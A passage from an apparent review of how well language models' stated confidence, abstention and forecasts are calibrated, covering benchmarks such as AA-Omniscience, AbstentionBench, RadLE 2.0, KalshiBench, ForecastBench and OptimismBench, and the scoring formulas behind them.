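| *Beyond Confidence* | 12 models, with GPT, Claude and Gemini named only by family | Standard and Hard tasks | Stated confidence and other self-assessments | Signed gap, ECE | More overconfident on Hard tasks for every model |
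| Sung and colleagues | Six models from 2023 and 2024 | 243 questions with clues | Token probability in the tournament; both signals outside it | Buzzes, CalScore, ECE | Good human teams judged better than models when to answer |
| Oliveira | Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 questions and 12 factual questions | Stated confidence | Correlation, Brier score with penalties | Four models gave nearly constant confidence on the 12 factual questions |

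The most consistent finding across studies is that models' stated confidence is less well calibrated on harder questions, which helps explain why the same model can look good in one study and poor in another. The stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.07 on ConfidenceBench, where it got 76% of the questions right. Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.20 for it on SimpleQA, at 48% accuracy, and 0.46 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, at about 20%. It was better calibrated than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in all three tests, so a comparison between models may carry over to new questions even when the size of the error does not.

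The unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench are an exception to the pattern, because the better models were underconfident on them even though they were the hardest category for the human volunteer. The prompts may explain the difference from LifeEval. The ConfidenceBench prompt specified which number to write for a guess, whereas the models in LifeEval had to work out that a one-year margin called for about 10% confidence.

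The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Michael and colleagues found a large advantage for reasoning models, but they compared different models. ConfidenceBench's test of GPT-5 is the better experiment because it changed only the reasoning effort. The benefit was modest, with no further gain above the standard setting.

None of the studies in the table covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. ConfidenceBench has the newest models with named versions, but its latest are GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, so it also lacks GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, the direct predecessors of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It includes no xAI model, and Wang and colleagues tested Grok 4.20 only without reasoning. ffrench-Constant and colleagues plan a public leaderboard that scores new models as companies release them. Because the questions are private, outsiders would have to trust the researchers' answer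 key, as they now have to trust a developer's.

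## Outside tests of whether models decline to answer

Most people never ask a chatbot to give its confidence as a percentage. They get either an answer or some version of "I don't know", and an abstention test measures how well the model chooses between the two.

A model needs some estimate of whether it is right to choose well between answering and declining, so abstention is related to calibration. But from that choice, a tester can tell only whether the estimate is above or below a single threshold, and doesn't know where the threshold is. A model that answers whenever its confidence is above 60% behaves the same way at 65% as at 99%, so a tester can't check whether its 99% answers are right more often than its 65% answers. If the model answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 of them right, its accuracy on those answers is 80%, but its average confidence in them could have been 70%, 80%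 or 95%.

A model that states perfectly calibrated percentages may still answer every question because its developer trained it always to try. A poorly calibrated model could abstain perfectly if its confidence were above the threshold for answering on every question it got right and below it on every question it got wrong. Some refusals also have nothing to do with uncertainty, such as those of OpenAI's models in response to ConfidenceBench questions about the text of copyrighted books.

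### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

Adam Kalai and three colleagues, two of them also at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because the field's tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

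On benchmarks that score both abstentions and wrong answers as zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore rank higher than one with the same knowledge that abstains, even though most users would prefer the model that abstains.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose picking a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. The expected score of a guess is then

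$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and even an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses a point on average. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

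They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing some invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the same reasoning to training, where a reward that favours confident, detailed answers over accurate ones teaches the model to produce detailed fabrications.

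The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it describes a test-taker whose answers are chosen only to maximize its score. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from benchmarks. Developers can reward abstention in training regardless of how public leaderboards score it, and Kalai and colleagues did not show experimentally that changing the scoring makes a model guess less.

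The proposal by Kalai and colleagues would also make abstention tests more informative about calibration. Each question would state how confident the model must be to answer and the penalty for a wrong answer. A tester could then ask the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% and check whether the model answers less often and more reliably as the threshold rises, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. This would test calibration at several confidence levels instead of one, without requiring the model to state a probability.

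### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

The most widely quoted abstention figures for commercial models come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5. It contains 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used frontier models to make sure that the set was hard enough. Models answer from memory and are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

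Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Write $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the numbers of replies in these four groups. Then

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it did not get right. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* cautioned against this for Gemini 3 Flash, which had a rate of 91%. A model with that rate that gets half the questions right answers about 45% of all questions wrongly.

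Hedged replies mostly count as abstentions. If a model says it doesn't know but the answer might be one of two people, the grader marks the reply as not attempted, even when one of them is correct.

The net score deducts one point for a mistake, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai's scheme. But the instructions don't mention the size of the penalty. A model might answer only when its confidence is at least 90%, and would then lose points on average by abstaining on questions it had a 70% chance of getting right. A low score can therefore mean that a model's confidence is inaccurate, or that its confidence is accurate but its threshold for answering doesn't match the penalty.

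When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of only 16% but a better net score than GPT-5, because its hallucination rate was 26%.

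### When accuracy and hallucinations rise together

A model can learn more facts, make no additional mistakes and still get a higher hallucination rate. The table shows a made-up model and two possible successors, each tested on 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 29% | 30 |
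| Successor that learned ten facts | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
| Successor that also guesses more | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 33% | 30 |

The first successor is better in every way that matters to a user. It gives the same number of wrong answers as the old model, and its hallucination rate rises only because that number is divided by a smaller total of questions not answered correctly. The second successor has as much knowledge as the first but guesses more often, which leaves its net score no better than the old model's.

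Claude Opus 5 falls between these two cases. When it was released in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy was 7 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%. Anthropic's own run on the public questions also showed increases in both accuracy and hallucinations.

If Opus 4.8 got 50 of every 100 questions right, a hallucination rate of 36% would mean 18 wrong answers. Opus 5 would then get 57 right and, at a rate of 50%, 21 or 22 wrong. Seven more right answers and no new wrong ones would have raised the rate to 42%, so a little under half of the 14-point rise comes from the smaller denominator and the rest from extra wrong answers. The chance that an answer is wrong would hardly change, going from about 26% to 27% if partial answers are left out. The 50% rate therefore sounds more alarming than it should to someone deciding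 whether to trust an answer from Opus 5, but it is relevant to someone who relies on the model to decline questions it can't answer.

The figure is also uncertain. A later edition of the leaderboard, from before the release of Fable 5.1, lists Opus 5 with an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37. The gap between those numbers means that it answered about 24% of questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 62%. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several grading checks to a newer model, which may explain part of the difference between editions. Anthropic's run gave a net score of 49 on the same scale. Jackson and colleagues chose the public tenth of the questions so that models would score about the same on it as on the full set, so the gap between 37 and 49 is more likely to come from differences in settings or grading than from the choice of questions.

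Artificial Analysis writes the questions, runs the test and grades the replies itself, so this is a much more independent check than a system card. But it is not fully independent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to test the model before its public release.

### The newest flagships

GPT-6 Astra was much more cautious than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Opus 5 was less cautious than its own. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Astra's hallucination rate at maximum reasoning effort was 51%, down from 92% for Sol, while its accuracy rose by 4 points. Sol almost never abstained when it lacked the answer, and Astra gives about half as many wrong answers. At release, Astra and Opus 5 had almost the same hallucination rate.

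In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and began a new edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Most models score lower on it, so its figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. The next table gives values for four current models. The values marked "calculated" come from applying the formulas above to the published figures.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
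|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | About 59% (calculated) | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 66% or lower | 57% or lower (calculated) | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | About 69% (calculated) | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | Below 50% (calculated) | 4% | 46 or lower |

Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. Fable's 9 extra right answers come with 17 extra wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon is even more cautious. It gives a wrong answer to fewer than one in twenty of the questions it doesn't get right, but it gets fewer than half of all questions right.

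The Claude figures may also describe more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the benchmark's questions. The leaderboard entry for Fable 5.1 also includes a fallback. This fairly tests the product that customers use, but the result doesn't show how reliably Fable on its own declines questions it would get wrong.

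A model that can answer few questions correctly can still easily get a low hallucination rate by declining the rest. In the September edition, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. High accuracy alone is no better a guide. In the spring, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but its net score of 20 put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 33. GPT-5.5's accuracy and net score imply that it answered 37% of all questions wrongly.

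### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, so a model should abstain only when it doesn't know the answer. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025, covers more reasons to abstain. It combines 20 datasets of questions, including some that nobody can answer, some that leave out necessary information and some that rest on a false premise. If someone asks how long a car journey takes without giving the speed, the model should point out that the speed is missing.

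Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were little better at abstaining. Reasoning training made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions, the focus of such training. This fits the guessing argument, because developers usually train reasoning on problems with a checkable answer, where a model gets no reward for pointing out that a problem has no solution. A carefully written instruction led to more abstentions, but the researchers concluded that it didn't fix the underlying weakness.

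Later results show that reasoning models can decline to answer instead of guessing. The model with the lowest hallucination rate in the spring 2026 edition of AA-Omniscience was a reasoning version of Grok 4.20. More reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra, which had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. These results don't overturn AbstentionBench, because they concern missing knowledge rather than faulty questions and don't compare a model before and after reasoning training. A model that declines to give a date it can't recall may still make up the missing speed in the car problem.

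### Radiology cases and the option to hand over

RadLE 2.0, a test from July 2026, covers both abstention and stated confidence. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built it as the successor to the test in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, September 2025). On the earlier test, radiologists got 83% of diagnoses right and the best model got about 30%.

The new version has 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns the full ten points, a wrong one with high confidence loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000 points. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

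Fable 5 scored about 231 points below the radiologists. Answering "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer at full confidence would gain a model ten points, so 24 such changes would have put it ahead, assuming it made that many fully confident mistakes. The lab reports that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more. This was clearest for open-weight models and models built for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

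The score rewards good judgment about when to answer, but it may not reward calibration. Suppose that every confidence level puts the same number of points at risk as it can win. If a model stakes $s$ points on a diagnosis with probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$s\,p - s\,(1-p) = s\,(2p-1)$$

Whenever $p$ is above 50%, a larger stake gives a higher expected score, so the best strategy is to claim full confidence. Below 50%, it is to say "I don't know". A model that honestly reports medium confidence in a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right would score lower than one that always claims to be certain. The Brier score doesn't have this problem because it is a proper scoring rule.

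#### Three measures and three leaders

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists'. Fable 5 led on the confidence-weighted score, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on the lab's handover index. The index combines how reliable the model's own diagnoses are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist.

Three invented models show how the leaders can differ. Each sees 200 cases and gives all its diagnoses with full confidence.

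| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points | Reliability of diagnoses given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 400 | 60% |
| Model B | 100 | 25 | 75 | 50% | 750 | 80% |
| Model C | 80 | 5 | 115 | 40% | 750 | 94% |

Model A has the highest accuracy because it diagnoses every case, and accuracy doesn't count its 80 misdiagnoses against it. Models B and C both score far more points than A. The weight the index gives to each part determines which of the two is better at handing cases over to radiologists. Model C makes very few mistakes but leaves the radiologists 115 cases, while model B leaves them 40 fewer but makes 20 more misdiagnoses. A hospital with few radiologists might prefer B, and one with enough staff might prefer C.

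The Decoder reports that Meta recently cut Muse Spark 1.1's hallucination rate by nearly half, because the model declines to answer more often instead of answering incorrectly. Grok 4.5 had more knowledge than its predecessor but hallucinated considerably more.

When these results came out, the CRASH Lab had announced but not yet published a full scientific paper. Its comparison also covers models from different generations. Gemini 3 Pro is much older than Fable 5, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor Gemini 4 was publicly available at the time, so the order of the models may change quickly. In the first version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro overtook radiologists in training on accuracy after only about three months.

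## Tests on forecasts and uncertain events

A model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that took place after its training ended. Forecasting questions therefore have an advantage in testing calibration over questions with known answers, where high confidence may only mean the model has seen the answer before. A probability is also the natural reply to a question like "Will the central bank cut rates in March?", because even the best-informed person can't be certain.

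The advantage is weaker in a backtest, where researchers use past events and try to hide the outcomes from the model. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, warns that search tools can let later information through. It also cites evidence that models can't reliably ignore an outcome they have learned, even when told to. A live test avoids both problems, but the tester has to wait for the events, so the results always lag behind the newest models.

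### Skill compared with the base rate

Some events are much easier to forecast than others. If only 5% of the events in a test happen, someone who forecasts 5% every time gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0475 without knowing anything about any of them. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with someone who always gives the base rate, which is the share $\bar{y}$ of events in the test that happened:

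$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\bar{y}\,(1-\bar{y})}$$

If 40% of the events happen, the base-rate forecast scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a forecaster who scores 0.18 has a skill of 0.25. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and a negative skill means the base rate would have done better. The comparison is slightly harsh on forecasters, since nobody knows the exact base rate of a test in advance.

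The denominator is the uncertainty term from the three-part split of the Brier score, so the skill score can also be written as

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability here is the squared calibration error. A forecaster can therefore have zero skill either by knowing nothing or by knowing a good deal but stating it with the wrong confidence. If resolution and reliability are both 0.05, the skill is zero, but correcting the calibration alone would raise it to about 0.21.

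### KalshiBench

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All the questions resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, according to the paper. Each model received the question and the rules for settling it, then gave an answer and a number from 0 to 100.

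In the published results, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.120, and the only positive skill score, 0.057. That skill score is correct for the forecasts as Nel scored them. Of the 300 events, 121 happened, so a forecast of the base rate for every event scores 0.241, and Claude scored 0.227. The other four models appear to have done far worse, and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had an ECE of 0.395.

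Much of that difference probably comes from a misunderstanding of the prompt. The models were supposed to give their confidence that the answer was "yes", even when they had answered "no". Claude mostly did this, with 177 numbers below 50 for its 191 "no" answers. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It almost certainly gave its confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated "no, 95% sure" as a 95% forecast of "yes". As a result, two of the paper's figures for GPT-5.2 conflict. One table lists an accuracy of 33.7% at confidence of 90% or more, while another lists an error rate of 27.7% above 90%.

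Nel also reports each model's average confidence with numbers below 50 treated as confidence in the opposite outcome, which avoids the problem. Those averages, the confidence on wrong answers and the published bins are together enough to recalculate the Brier scores approximately. The last two columns of the table treat numbers below 50 the same way.

| Model | Accuracy | Published ECE | Published skill | Average confidence minus accuracy | Skill (recalculated) |
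|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.057 | 4.5 points | About 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | −0.407 | 9.4 points | About 0.07 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | −0.446 | 12.3 points | About 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning | 65.3% | 0.395 | −0.799 | 14.8 points | About −0.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | −0.437 | 16.0 points | About −0.09 |

The main finding, that Claude ranks first and every model is overconfident, still holds after the recalculation, but the claim that only Claude beat the base rate does not. Most of the recalculated skill scores are so close to zero that another 300 questions could easily change their signs. The events also fell within 46 days and more than a quarter concerned sports, so some outcomes were probably related.

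The models' low skill is unsurprising because they had no access to current news. Without that information, a calibrated model would have stayed closer to the base rate, but GPT-5.2 gave about a third of its answers with a confidence of 90% or more.

Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but this rests largely on GPT-5.2's inflated calibration error and on a comparison between different companies' models. A tournament that Metaculus ran in early 2026 offers a better comparison, because it included eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned. In all eight pairs, the bot that reasoned more scored better. The score combines knowledge and calibration, so the result doesn't prove that reasoning improved calibration, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning seriously harms forecasts.

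### ForecastBench ranks accuracy

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continuously updated test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. The institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been exceptionally accurate.

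In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The announcement covers accuracy and rank but gives no calibration figure. It relies on superforecasts last collected in 2024. The institute extends these to newer questions with a statistical method that it expects to become less reliable over time.

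ForecastBench reports its results as a Brier Index. The examples in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* fit this formula, before any adjustment for the difficulty of the questions:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

Suppose half of all events happen. A forecaster who always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated. One who always gives 90% or 10%, and is on the right side 70% of the time, is overconfident by 20 points. Both have a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50%, so a reader can't tell from the index whether to trust a forecast of 90%.

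The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that entrants in the tournament category receive the current market forecast with each market question. A system that copied this number would be as well calibrated as the market, even if it could not judge its own uncertainty. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared entrants with the market prices they had received. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11, 442 scored worse than those prices, and none beat them after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

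Early rankings can also be unstable. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below it by April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, because it sells superforecasters' predictions. These criticisms mainly concern the claim of parity, but copying would also be a problem for any calibration curves the institute published, unless it separated the systems that saw a market price from those that didn't.

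### What Metaculus has published

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots made forecasts on 297 questions. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score for the ten best bots against the professionals is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{probability from the bot team}}{\text{probability from the professional team}}$$

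If the question resolves no, the score uses the two probabilities of "no". The bots' average was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1.25 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the average was −20.03, which corresponds to a probability about 18% lower.

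This is a large improvement relative to people, but a relative score can't show calibration. If both teams gave 90% to events that happen 70% of the time, the average score would be zero and both would be badly overconfident. The model leaderboard, Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, is similarly limited because it shows a single score for each model. Metaculus notes that it can also measure calibration and discrimination from the probabilities it collects. It did publish a calibration curve for its professionals after the first tournament, in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, because some of their most confident forecasts had turned out wrong.

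#### Evidence from recalibration

The best indirect evidence on the bots' calibration comes from an attempt to correct it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. This method replaces each probability $p$ with

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to events whose outcomes are known. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and a forecast of 10% becomes 25%. As long as $b$ is positive, the formula changes the probabilities but keeps the forecasts in the same order, so any gain in the Brier score comes from better calibration.

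The correction improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. By the decomposition of the Brier score, the mean squared calibration error before the correction was at least that large, so the bots' root-mean-square calibration error was at least about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.016). This is a rough figure for bots from 2025, and it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

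Recalibration can change whether an AI forecaster beats a human crowd. In a backtest described in the same review, an AI forecaster known as 539 had a Brier score of 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after it. The human crowd scored 0.0952, so the system beat the crowd only after a correction that the crowd's forecasts had not received.

Many builders correct their bots' forecasts in cruder ways. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prizewinners said they capped their bots' probabilities so that a single misreading of the news could not produce a disastrous forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that uses Platt scaling as its final step. Such a system's calibration depends on its search tools, the averaging of several forecasts and the final correction. A customer who asks the underlying model for a probability gets none of these, so a good result for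 the system would not show that the model's own probabilities are well calibrated.

### Success and failure of the same plan

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, test models without waiting for any outcome. They wrote 60 short scenarios about subjects such as exams, business and health, and asked each model for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. They call the difference "Skew":

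$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

If a model gives a plan a 70% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure, the sum is 115 and the Skew is +15. The errors in the two estimates must add up to 15 points whatever the true chance is, so at least one estimate is wrong by 7.5 points or more. If the model instead answers 70% and 30%, the Skew is zero, but both estimates are wrong by 50 points if only 20% of such plans succeed. A nonzero Skew shows that a model's probabilities are inconsistent and puts a lower limit on its error, but a Skew of zero doesn't show that the model is calibrated.

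Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average Skew, ranging from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages. When a scenario stated the true probability, every model repeated it correctly, so the inconsistency appeared only when the models had to estimate it themselves.

Cho and Koshiyama call the fourteen models optimistic and the two Claude models pessimistic. Skew doesn't justify these labels, because it treats success and failure identically. A model that answers 45% for success and 70% for failure also has a Skew of +15 and would count as optimistic, although it gives failure the higher probability. The abstract's example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15 and would count as pessimistic.

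The average answers behind the scores show the same difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini gave success an average probability of about 57% and failure about 56%, which the researchers describe as joint inflation instead of optimism. The model may overestimate the probability of whatever the question mentions. Sonnet 4.6 gave success about 43% and failure about 49%. The researchers call the 49% "near-accurate" because it is close to 50%, but the scenarios have no outcomes, so nobody knows what an accurate figure would be.

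The direction also depends on the task. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, all seven had a positive Skew when they rated how significant the opportunities and risks were, but six had a negative Skew when they rated how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting. Adding a single sentence could have a larger effect than either tendency. GPT-5.4's average estimate differed by 20.5 points between favourable and unfavourable versions of the sentence, and Sonnet's by 25.8. Learning that a founder has ten years of experience should change an estimate somewhat, but without outcomes there is no way to tell how much.

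#### The explanation by training method

To look for a cause, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven open models before and after post-training. Post-training lowered Skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. They suggest that Llama's training puts more weight on helpfulness and Qwen's more on truthfulness.

The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that later training can change Skew in these models. The explanation for the change is still a hypothesis, as the researchers acknowledge, because the two families' training differs in many other ways and nobody has varied the reward alone. Lower Skew was also not always an improvement in the Qwen family, where one small model moved from −12.4 to −21.4, further from consistency. The explanation has even less support for the Claude models, because outsiders can't obtain the raw versions to compare. Haiku 4.5, a smaller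 Claude model, had a Skew of +6.1, so the company that trains a model doesn't by itself determine the direction of its Skew.

### From public events to private decisions

Most people who ask a model for a probability want to know about something that affects them more directly than an election, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time or a patient will return to hospital. Prediction markets choose events that interest the public and have clear outcomes. Journalists write about these events in advance, so a bot with a search tool can find plenty of information. A question about one company's supplier may have no public information, and the outcome may be a matter of opinion.

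The base rate can also change. In Metaculus' spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no, and Metaculus prompted its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo. A bot that forecast 33% for every event would have been calibrated there. In a company where 60% of such events happen, the same forecasts would be 27 points too low. Platt scaling fitted to public events carries the same risk, because it corrects the errors a system made on those events.

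Results on one public topic may not even hold for another. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 79% of the 47 entertainment questions but only 36% of the 11 cryptocurrency questions. Eleven questions are too few to show that the model is weak on cryptocurrency.

The findings most likely to apply elsewhere concern how a model handles probabilities in general. A company can repeat the OptimismBench check on its own decisions by asking for the chance of success and the chance of failure in separate conversations. If the answers add up to 115%, the model's numbers need correcting before anyone relies on them. To learn whether answers that add up to 100% are any more trustworthy, the company has to record the forecasts and compare them with the outcomes.

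## Tests of whether agents can predict their own success

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Someone who hands it a job wants to know whether the whole job will come out right. Good calibration on single questions is a poor guide to that, because small errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent. Then

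$$P(\text{success}) = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If an agent's true success rate is 98% per step, its chance of completing a 100-step task is about 13%. An agent that stated 99% confidence in each step would be overconfident by only one percentage point, which would be an excellent result on a question-answering test. But its forecast for the whole task would be about 37%, almost three times the true chance. *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies* (2025) recommends short sequences of actions for this reason.

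Steps are rarely independent in practice. Errors may cluster in certain tasks. If an agent never fails a step on half its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, it averages 99% per step but completes about 57% of the tasks. Agents can also repair mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right, then notices and fixes half of its errors, has an effective reliability of 99.5% per step and completes about 61% of its tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that an agent is less likely to repair a mistake it is confident in, because later steps then build on it. Steps may also get harder as a task goes on, in which case a per-step success rate measured on short tasks is too high for long ones.

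It is also often unclear what a "right" step is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that long tasks have many valid solutions, so several different actions may be correct at the same point, and only the final outcome can serve as the label. Confidence at step $t$ is then a forecast of the final result, given everything that has happened so far:

$$c_t \approx P(\text{task succeeds} \mid \text{history up to step } t)$$

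A tester can ask an agent to predict its own success at any time. A prediction made before the work helps a user decide whether to start, one made during the work helps them decide whether to stop, and one made afterwards helps them decide whether to check the result.

### An estimate after every tool call

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested agents on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It covered ten commercial models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 twice, with and without reasoning. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, it estimated the probability that it would fix the bug with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

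Every model overestimated its success. The paper plots each model's predicted and actual success rates but doesn't list the numbers. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end of a task than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

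The prompt probably affected these results, though it's hard to say in which direction. In it, the researchers said they would judge the models on the accuracy of their estimates, which should encourage caution. They also said that 70 calls were more than the task strictly required, which may have raised the models' confidence.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write a short program, which it could accept or decline. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar, so accepting was profitable on average only if the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1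 barely changed its behaviour after failing and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose, but its stated confidence fell much less and remained too high. The researchers had switched off reasoning, so models that reason before deciding may behave differently.

### The same tasks before, during and after

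Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates from all three stages. They tested three commercial models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose fixes change 107 lines of code on average. A second agent built on the same model made the estimates. Depending on the stage, it saw only the task and existing code, the work so far, or the finished fix. It could read files but not change them.

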